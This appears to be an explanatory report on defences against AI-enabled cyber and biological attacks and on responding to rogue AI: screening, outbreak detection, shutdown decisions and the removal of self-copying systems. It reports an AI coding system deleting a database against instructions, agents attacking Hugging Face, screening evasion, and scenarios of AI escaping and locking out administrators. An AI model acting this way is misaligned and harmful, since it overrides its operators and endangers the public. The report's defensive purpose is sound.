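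Machine-checked proofs can help protect software against AI-assisted attack. Programmers write an exact description of what the code must do, then a proof that it always does so, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every possible input, including those that no one thought to test. One well-known example of software proved correct this way is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls what everything else may do. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years, but AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that time.

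A proof shows only that a program matches its description. If the programmers forgot to require that one patient can't see another's records, a program that shows them to everyone could still pass. A proof also usually assumes that the hardware works as intended, and it doesn't stop an administrator from giving his password to a criminal. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will be deciding what to prove.

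Isolation limits the damage from whatever flaws remain. A program that displays X-rays might get permission only to read one image and draw it on the screen. An attacker who took over the program would then get one X-ray instead of the hospital's whole network. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that computer scientists have known how to build systems this way since the 1960s and 1970s. Newer projects include CHERI, which builds the limits into the computer's processor.

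Isolation fails if an attacker can take over the part that enforces it. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. Every other program relies on the kernel, which is why a proof for a small one like seL4 is valuable. Isolated systems also need some connections to other systems. A hospital's records system, for example, must exchange data with the laboratory and the pharmacy, and an intruder can use the same connections.

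Few organizations use these methods. Peterson and colleagues, writing around 2017, blamed the cost of replacing software worth trillions of dollars. They proposed gradually building secure systems inside the existing ones, much as cities require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes whenever they renovate. They considered the software that runs the electric grid the most urgent place to start. But they expected that after a major attack, frightened organizations would put even more effort into familiar methods, because an emergency is a bad time to experiment. The response to the PHP flaws fits that prediction, though a month was too short for anyone to redesign much.

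Some attacks will succeed whatever software is used, and the victims will need to rebuild from backups, which can be slow even when the copies exist. A hospital that can restore 20 servers a day needs 20 days to restore 400, and it may not know its real speed until it has practiced. Practice also reveals problems that are hard to foresee. When the National Security Agency's network was working again, its leaders still had to stagger employees' arrivals because logging in put the heaviest load on the system, according to a source quoted by Matishak.

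Backups cannot undo the theft of secrets. Restoring a system from a backup may also restore the flaw that let the attacker in, or hidden access set up months earlier, so the attacker can return. Backups also cannot repair damaged machinery. According to Peterson and colleagues, a cyberattack on the US electric grid could cause physical damage that takes months to repair and leaves several states without power.

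## What protects people against engineered pandemics?

Criminals can copy a software exploit for free and use it from anywhere, but a biological attack takes physical work. An attacker has to know what to make, get the materials and equipment, and have enough practical skill to use them. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, also tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, despite having money and members with scientific training.

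Each of these requirements gives society a chance to intervene. AI companies can refuse to give dangerous advice, suppliers can check orders and customers, and laboratories can control who uses their equipment. If a disease gets out anyway, health officials can detect it, people can slow its spread with respirators and cleaner air, and drug companies can develop vaccines and treatments.

Language models mostly supply information. They make an attack much more likely only if would-be attackers are held back by a lack of information, or if the models can also make up for a lack of skill.

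### How much AI helps beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial on this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Their tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

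In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict what share of people would complete three core wet-lab tasks with and without AI. The forecasts were about 27% with AI and 12% without. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The work was much harder than the forecasters expected, and AI helped less.

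AI may still have helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have failed to detect a doubling of the odds almost two-thirds of the time.

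The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

Earlier hands-on studies had 10 participants or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, randomized 10 employees and found no significant benefit from OpenAI's o1 model.

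AI helps beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. One of the laboratory trial's organizers notes in an essay for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most beginners in the trial still failed, even though they could use o3.

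A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants attempt the tasks separately. But the trial may understate what AI can now do. Participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the filters for dangerous biology turned off, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended.

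Newer AI models score higher on a test of practical virology problems. In 2025, o3 scored about 44%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 21.6% for experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, saw no sudden jump in ability. High scores on such tests did not translate into success in the laboratory in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much the extra points matter.

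Tests of AI models are becoming more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for papers tend to leave out the confusing results scientists see every day. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which the model had to run part of a simulated laboratory by itself. If AI can direct automated equipment, a beginner's lack of manual skill will be less of an obstacle.

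The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn many beginners into capable virologists in 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2027, and it is no evidence about people who already have laboratory training. They may be the first people AI makes dangerous, because they are better at spotting a model's mistakes and have fewer skills left to learn. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of such people.

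### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies began using screening software voluntarily a few years later.

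In April 2024, the US government made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, as described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the federal health preparedness office. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, which the White House published on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what the new policy requires. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological risks.) Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to:

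- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report suspicious orders; and
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

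It does not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for such a law in an open letter, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped organize the letter. Manufacturers that screen have a commercial reason to want a law, since they compete with firms that avoid the expense.

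*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes a report from the journal Science in which several experts welcome the policy but point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about pieces of DNA too short for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for synthesizers cover only new machines, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. NIST has a great deal to do in under a year, without guaranteed funding.

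The policy is also American, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own policies.

Screening has to cover most of the market, and attackers must not know which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). If he knows which suppliers don't screen, his chance of being caught is zero. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) therefore include keeping such information secret among their goals for 2030. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects and helped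 pay for Hong and colleagues' trial.

AI can also help people get around screening software. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that screening programs missed many dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of evading screening, but it refused every request with its normal safeguards on. An open-weight model of similar ability would have no dependable safeguards, so suppliers should improve their screening software before one appears.

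Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less reliable than they once hoped. They are starting to work on other places to stop an attacker, such as automated laboratories, companies that do experiments for hire, and suppliers of live pathogens. They also want better ways to report suspicions to the police. This seems wise, because a supplier that refuses an order without reporting it leaves the buyer free to try elsewhere.

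### Finding an outbreak early

Most tests for disease look for something already known. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus nobody was looking for. Software then searches the results for anything that resembles a known threat or is rapidly becoming more common. Chinese laboratories identified the virus that causes COVID-19 this way at the end of 2019, in samples from patients with unexplained pneumonia.

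Patient samples contain a lot of the virus, but a doctor must first notice that something is unusual. Wastewater sampling covers a whole city, including people who feel well, but very little of the genetic material in sewage comes from any one human virus. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, the new virus accounts for one in 10 million genetic fragments, and that analysts need to see 10 of its fragments to be confident. They must then read 100 million fragments, which costs $100 per sample at an assumed price of $1 per million.

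Detecting the outbreak when only 0.1% of the city is infected would require reading a billion fragments, which would cost $1,000. If infections double every week, spending the extra $900 would reveal the outbreak about 23 days earlier (7 × log₂ 10). At these prices, even daily samples from hundreds of cities would be cheap compared with a pandemic, though laboratory staff and equipment would add to the cost.

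In practice, warnings have been shorter. In New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020, Yale researchers found that virus levels in sewage rose 6 to 8 days before officials reported the corresponding test results, but at most 2 days before patients took those tests. Most of the lead therefore came from slow reporting. The researchers also knew which virus to look for.

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Many countries had several weeks' notice of COVID-19 and used the time badly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats that pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in how the United States monitors disease. A city needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it distribute respirators or close schools. Otherwise, officials may wait for certainty while cases multiply.

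### Respirators that work against anything airborne

Zaremba favors "pathogen-agnostic" defenses, which work against many germs and don't require anyone to identify the disease first. A respirator, for example, filters particles out of the air whether they carry influenza or a newly engineered pathogen. An attacker with AI might choose from many pathogens or alter one to evade existing vaccines, but a respirator would still filter any that spread through the air.

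An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. Some air leaks around the edges, so US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 reduces the particles the wearer breathes in by a factor of 10. Early in 2020, the US national stockpile had about 12 million N95s. Health officials estimated that the country could need up to 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic.

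Reusable respirators would be easier to stockpile than disposable ones. They have a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters, and cost roughly $30. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion, plus storage and spare filters. Giving the same workers one disposable N95 a day for six months would take 9 billion respirators, which would cost about $9 billion at $1 each. Essential workers are a sensible group to start with. If a disease is deadly enough, power plant and water company employees may refuse to come to work without good protection, and many more people could die if power and water supplies fail.

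The main problem with respirators is getting people to wear them. In a randomized trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign raised the share of people properly wearing masks from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. The campaign used cloth and surgical masks, which protect less well than respirators, and most people still did not wear one properly. People would probably be more willing to wear respirators in a deadlier pandemic, but they would still take them off to eat and sleep.

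### Cleaner indoor air

Clean air protects people who do nothing at all. When an infected person is in a room, the germs in the air build up until ventilation removes them as fast as the person breathes them out. If the air is well mixed, the level settles at:

C = E / (V × k)

Here E is the number of infectious particles the person breathes out each hour, V is the volume of the room, and k is the number of times clean air replaces the room's air each hour. Filters that raise k from 2 to 6 cut the level of particles to a third. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least five air changes an hour. A fan taped to a few furnace filters costs under $100 and can make a large difference in a classroom, though it is noisy.

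Far-ultraviolet light could do much more. At a wavelength of around 222 nanometers, it damages viruses and bacteria but hardly gets through the outer layer of dead skin cells or the tears that cover the eye, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. British researchers tested five lamps in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour, and the level of a common bacterium in the air fell by 98%. Getting the same result with ventilation would have taken another 184 air changes an hour.

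A 98% reduction in germs may reduce infections by less than 98%, because two people talking face to face can infect each other before the light has had time to work, and people also catch diseases in places without lamps. Few trials have measured how many infections far-ultraviolet light prevents in ordinary buildings. The lamps produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, and there is less evidence about decades of exposure to the lamps than about a few months. A country could hand out stockpiled respirators within days, but equipping millions of rooms with lamps would take years, so most of the installation has to happen before an outbreak.

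### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines and many drugs have to match the disease, but they can protect people anywhere. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and volunteers received the first doses in March. US regulators authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, after a trial in which it prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases. The US government spent more than $10 billion to speed up vaccines and treatments.

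An effective pill took longer. Paxlovid reduced hospitalizations and deaths by almost 90% in a trial of unvaccinated people at high risk, but US regulators did not authorize it until December 2021.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. AI can help design vaccines, but in 2020 design took only days, and most of the time went into testing and manufacturing. Governments could shorten those steps by keeping factories ready, agreeing on trial plans in advance, and testing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses. The prototypes will not help much if an engineered virus behaves unlike its relatives.

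Even if a vaccine arrives in 100 days, an uncontrolled outbreak can grow large first. If 100 infections double every week, they become about 2 million in that time. If respirators and cleaner air slow the doubling to once a month, they become only about 1,000. These measures are worth having even if they don't stop the outbreak, because more people will still be healthy when the vaccine arrives.

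### What it takes to shrink an outbreak

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose that each case of a new disease infects three others. Respirators cut transmission by 50%, and cleaner air cuts what remains by 40%. Each case then infects:

3 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.9

With respirators alone, each case would still cause 1.5 more on average, and with cleaner air alone, 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing. With both, each case would cause only 0.9 more, so an outbreak that starts with 100 cases would end after about 1,000 in total (100 / (1 − 0.9)).

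Now suppose that only half the population has both measures, and that everyone mixes at random. The measures together cut transmission by 70% for half of the people and by nothing for the rest:

3 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95

The outbreak grows quickly. If half the population has respirators and a separately chosen half has cleaner air, the figure changes slightly, to 1.8 (3 × 0.75 × 0.8). The table shows what happens after ten rounds of infection, ignoring the immunity people gain by recovering.

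| Who has the measures | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Half the population has both | 1.95 | 79,000 |
| Half has each, chosen separately | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Everybody has both | 0.9 | 35 |

In this example, about 95% of people would need both measures for each case to infect fewer than one other person on average. People also do not mix at random. If those without protection mostly meet one another, as they might in a poor district with crowded housing, each case among them will infect nearly three others.

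People need protection everywhere they could be infected, including at home. If a third of infections happen at home, where nobody wears a respirator and the air is no cleaner than before, the figure is 1.6 even when everybody has both measures everywhere else. Families would also need air cleaners at home, or somewhere else for infected people to stay. Adding a third measure, such as isolating people who test positive, may be easier than getting the first two to 95%. The measures also need to be independent, because respirators and air filters could both run short if they depend on the same factories.

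### Threats that would get past these defenses

Some natural diseases are already too contagious for the measures in the example to contain. A person with measles infects 12 or more others in a population without immunity. A 70% reduction would still leave at least 3.6 infections per person, so people would also have to stay apart until they could get a vaccine.

Respirators and clean air do little against a disease that spreads by touch, sex, food or insects, and they can't protect crops or livestock. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so reducing transmission won't help, and hospitals need treatments ready beforehand. A disease with a long silent period might infect much of the population before anyone fell ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. Metagenomic sequencing could help detect a slow disease, but only if the germ was in the samples and someone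 recognized it as dangerous.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. Several simultaneous outbreaks would be especially hard to handle because they would all require the same laboratories, hospital beds and respirators. Most plans also assume that no one will deliberately adapt the threat to get around them, but a person or AI system could keep releasing new viruses to find the weakest defense.

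Scientists have also warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so human immune systems might fail to recognize them and natural predators might be unable to digest them. If they became established in soil and water, people might need protection for the rest of their lives, which no stockpile could provide. Prevention is therefore far more promising than resilience for this threat, and many of the scientists who studied the risk concluded that nobody should create such bacteria.

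Unlike a human attacker, a rogue AI would not have to worry about catching the disease or infecting relatives, although it might still depend on people to keep its computers running. But an AI without a body needs people or machines to do the laboratory work, so it is particularly important for automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire to know who their customers are.

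## What can be done once an AI system is out of control?

Patches, DNA screening and respirators protect people from an attack without stopping the attacker. If the attacker is an AI system that has escaped its operators, someone also has to find it and shut it down. In July, OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running in its own tests. Nobody would have an off switch for a system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world, although President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

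### From a mishap to a catastrophe

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organization Apollo Research, tried to find out what people mean by loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. For example, one coding system deleted an entire database after its user had told it to change nothing.
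- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The main example is extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios involved bounded loss of control and four ended in extinction. Stix and colleagues set the threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapting the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face cost OpenAI millions, so it would probably count as a deviation.

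Stix and colleagues use the same monetary estimate for how much harm an incident does and for how hard it is to stop. This is a crude measure, because a system that had done little damage but that nobody could remove would rate as minor, though it might be far more dangerous than an expensive accident that was already over.

How severe an incident becomes depends partly on what the AI system could access beforehand. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability," in which a system has or could get enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People might create this state by letting AI run a power grid, or the system might gain access that nobody meant to give it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

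Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to push society into this state, and they think most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control. But that could take a very long time if people keep making a trigger less likely. They recommend trying to hold off the trigger indefinitely. They would give each AI system only the access its task requires, monitor it closely, and prepare emergency plans in case those measures fail.

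### The stages of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sets out what such a plan has to cover:

1. Detection: someone notices that a system may be out of control.
2. Verification: someone confirms it.
3. Containment: responders cut the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centers, networks or electricity.
4. Neutralization: they remove the threat before they reconnect anything.
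5. Recovery: they restore services, repair the damage and use what they have learned to prepare for the next incident.

The paper deals mainly with the last three stages. Detection is a weak point, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND. Experts disagree on which warning signs matter most, and there is no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Governments depend largely on developers to notice and report problems, and there may be nobody watching a modified open-weight model.

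Containment should depend on the kind of incident. Some losses of control are accidents, as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. For these, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. If a system is working against people, officials should instead take increasingly severe steps, keeping each one in place until they are confident it is safe to lift.

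The paper also sorts responses by how much they disrupt everyone else:

| Class | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most one data center | A developer isolates or switches off a model |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Officials shut down several data centers or part of a network |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Officials cut off electricity across a country |

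Neutralization matters because lifting the restrictions too early could lead to another loss of control. The surest method would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment, but according to the paper, this would be so expensive that probably no one would do it except after an enormous disaster. The paper also warns against judging recovery by speed alone. A government that restored electricity quickly but kept its emergency powers, for example, would have recovered badly.

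### When to pull the plug

A shutdown should do less harm than it prevents, but officials will have to decide before they know how serious the incident is. Suppose that p is the chance that the alarm is real, e is the chance that the shutdown works, L is the loss it would prevent and C is its cost. On average, a shutdown is worthwhile if:

p × e × L > C

If a regional shutdown costs $10 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing a $200 billion disaster, officials should order it once they think the alarm is at least 10% likely to be real. If backup power and food stocks reduce the cost of the shutdown to $2 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. Preparing for a shutdown therefore lets officials act earlier and on weaker evidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that the threat of a shutdown may deter a hostile AI system only if people could survive one.

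The calculation is less helpful when the possible loss is human extinction, because a loss that large would justify a shutdown on almost any suspicion. A country that turned off its electricity each time would soon ruin itself. Officials need a reliable way to verify alarms, and they do not yet have one.

Even if officials decide to shut down an escaped AI system, they may be unable to do it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the system's power. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find the right computers. Data centers have backup power, which kept them running in two recent incidents when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues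 think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

### When no response would work

In some scenarios, people could never regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* offers no response plan for these, but proposes listing the conditions that would make recovery impossible and changing them in advance, so that the same incident would be extremely damaging but survivable.

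Some defenses could rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply however intelligent an AI system is. For example, robot hardware could require regular authorization from equipment that people control. Large power stations could keep physical off switches that no cyberattack could disable, and require two people to be present for a restart. An attacker would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuading people to help.

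This is a promising approach, but the paper's examples are only a start. Experts would need to keep the list up to date, and the paper leaves open which organization could do that. A country that installed the switches would still be exposed if its neighbors did not. The off switch at a power station is useful only if someone is willing to leave millions of people without electricity.

### RAND's last resorts

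Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He examined three options for RAND and found serious problems with all of them:

| Option | Purpose | Why it might fail | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses | Damage the electronics and power supply that the AI needs | Buildings and surge protection shield equipment to an unpredictable degree | Widespread damage to infrastructure and possible nuclear retaliation |
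| Shutting down the global internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | The internet has no central switch and a great many alternative routes | Disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure |
| Releasing specialized AI tools | Use up the computing power the AI needs, or find and delete its copies | The rogue AI might defeat them | The tools might also escape control |

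A nuclear electromagnetic pulse strong enough to be useful would cover only a small part of the world. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would have trouble distinguishing these explosions from the start of a nuclear war. Even if they didn't retaliate, the pulses might damage people's ability to fight the AI more than they damaged the AI.

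Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. More than 1,000 exchange points connect its networks, and companies have built or planned over 600 undersea cables. Many of the organizations that would have to cooperate are outside the United States. A shutdown would also leave the existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

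Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work, though still highly speculative. A tool that searched for copies of a rogue AI could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could seize. But restraints that kept the tool under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes using such tools mainly after containment, because they cannot immediately cut off an AI system's electricity or network connection.

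Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is essential. He also thinks countries would have better options if they planned together beforehand. But he leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, which might work well in the first hours or days after an escape. The system may still depend on a few identifiable computers then, so a fast local response could work better than any of the global options.

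### Why a spreading system is like an infestation

Killing half the cockroaches in a building achieves little if the rest replace them within a month. Similarly, a rogue AI with many copies shrinks only if people remove copies faster than it can add and sustain new ones. If N₀ is the number of copies at the start, g is the monthly growth rate and r is the share that people remove each month, the number after t months is:

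N = N₀ × (1 + g − r)^t

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of the AI system, new copies add 10% a month, and people remove 15% a month. The total would fall by 5% a month, taking more than a year to halve and about 15 years to drop below one copy. If people removed only 5% a month, the total would grow by 5% a month, even if they were deleting thousands of copies.

Delaying removal also makes it take longer. If nobody removes anything for the first year, the 10,000 copies become about 31,000. Removing 15% a month would then take almost two years to bring the total back to 10,000.

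Borders make this harder. Suppose that 80% of the copies are in countries that remove 15% a month, that the rest are in countries that remove none, and that copies do not move between the two groups:

| Months | Every country removes 15% | Countries with 80% of the copies remove 15%, the rest none | Every country removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 7,400 | 9,400 | 13,400 |
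| 12 | 5,400 | 10,600 | 18,000 |
| 24 | 2,900 | 22,000 | 32,300 |

In the middle column, the total falls for about five months, so the effort seems to be working. Meanwhile, the copies in the other countries keep multiplying, and after two years there are more than twice as many as at the start. In reality, those copies could also spread back into countries that had removed theirs.

The comparison with pests has limits. A capable model needs expensive chips, so it may run out of suitable computers long before it spreads as far as the table suggests. Security patches can keep it from returning to a computer, whereas cockroaches can return to a cleaned kitchen. But the last copies may be much harder to find than the first, which would slow the final stage of removal. The number of copies is also a poor guide to the danger, since one copy controlling a power grid could do more harm than a thousand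 on home computers.

The people who run computers would have to do most of the removal. Cloud companies can close accounts, network operators can disconnect infected machines, and businesses can rebuild their own systems. Governments can order some of this at home but have no such authority abroad. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* acknowledges that a country could deal with a widely distributed system only if other countries cooperated or if it violated their sovereignty. Violating their sovereignty could start a war during an emergency that already required everyone's help.

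### What is ready and what is only proposed

California law already requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, including loss of control. But a report to California does not oblige anyone in another country to act.

Emergency powers are less developed. In Britain, members of Parliament have proposed adding them to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) would let ministers order companies to remove or disable hardware and software for national security. Another, published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems they use. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the House of Commons heard in June that Britain lacked the sovereign capability to "pull the plug."

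ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows the bill was still at the committee stage there in late August. Even if a shutdown power became law, it would have little effect on copies running in other countries.

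*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an emergency response guide for generative AI services that a Chinese national technical committee issued in September 2025.

Exercises have started, but few seem to involve the people who would have to carry out a shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) describes AI company leaders also rehearsing, but for the anger of the public and Washington after a disaster, which may help their companies survive but will not help a hospital whose network has gone down.

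| Preparation | What exists | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | California's duty to report serious incidents | Mandatory reporting in more countries |
| Emergency powers | The European Commission's power to restrict models on the EU market | British powers to shut down data centers and AI systems |
| Exercises | RAND's simulations and company rehearsals | Regular tests involving governments and AI companies |
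| Contacts between states | General crisis arrangements, such as those for financial shocks | Agreed procedures for AI incidents that cross borders |

The think tank Chatham House suggests building on existing bodies, which would be faster than negotiating a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the United Nations could develop procedures for other AI incidents.

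Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A public authority would check these plans for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital planning to move its records to a data center that the government plans to switch off. There are precedents in other fields. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to agree on terms during a crisis. A registry would be fairly cheap, but companies may not want to reveal their plans or commit to expensive actions.

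### Keeping essential services running

If responding to a rogue AI means disconnecting networks, people will still need food, water, electricity and medical care. The computers may have to stay off for weeks, so being able to restore backups may not be enough. Essential services need a way to operate without AI, without the internet, or without both.

Electricity is the first priority because almost everything else depends on it. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours by sending workers to operate the substations by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them. A newer, more automated grid might have neither. Grid operators also need telephones or radios that work during a blackout, because people at different power stations must coordinate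 to restart a grid.

Even a partial fallback can buy a lot of time. Suppose that a city has enough food for S days of normal consumption. If people reduce consumption to a share u of normal, and distributors working by hand can still deliver a share f of normal supplies, the food lasts:

S / (u − f) days

At normal consumption, the city's food lasts five days without deliveries. If distributors can manage 40% of normal deliveries with paper records, it lasts just over eight days. If people also cut consumption to 60% of normal, it lasts 25 days. Once deliveries match consumption, it lasts indefinitely. The city could do this with printed lists of suppliers, some fuel for the trucks, and a rationing plan, none of which requires advanced technology.

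Hospitals need similar arrangements. They can regularly print the most important patient records, keep extra medicines, and decide which treatments to postpone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also identifies winter natural gas supplies in cold countries as a possible weak point. It treats food as the easiest place to begin, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. But it says that no government has acted on that research, and that the public does not know whether US plans could cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

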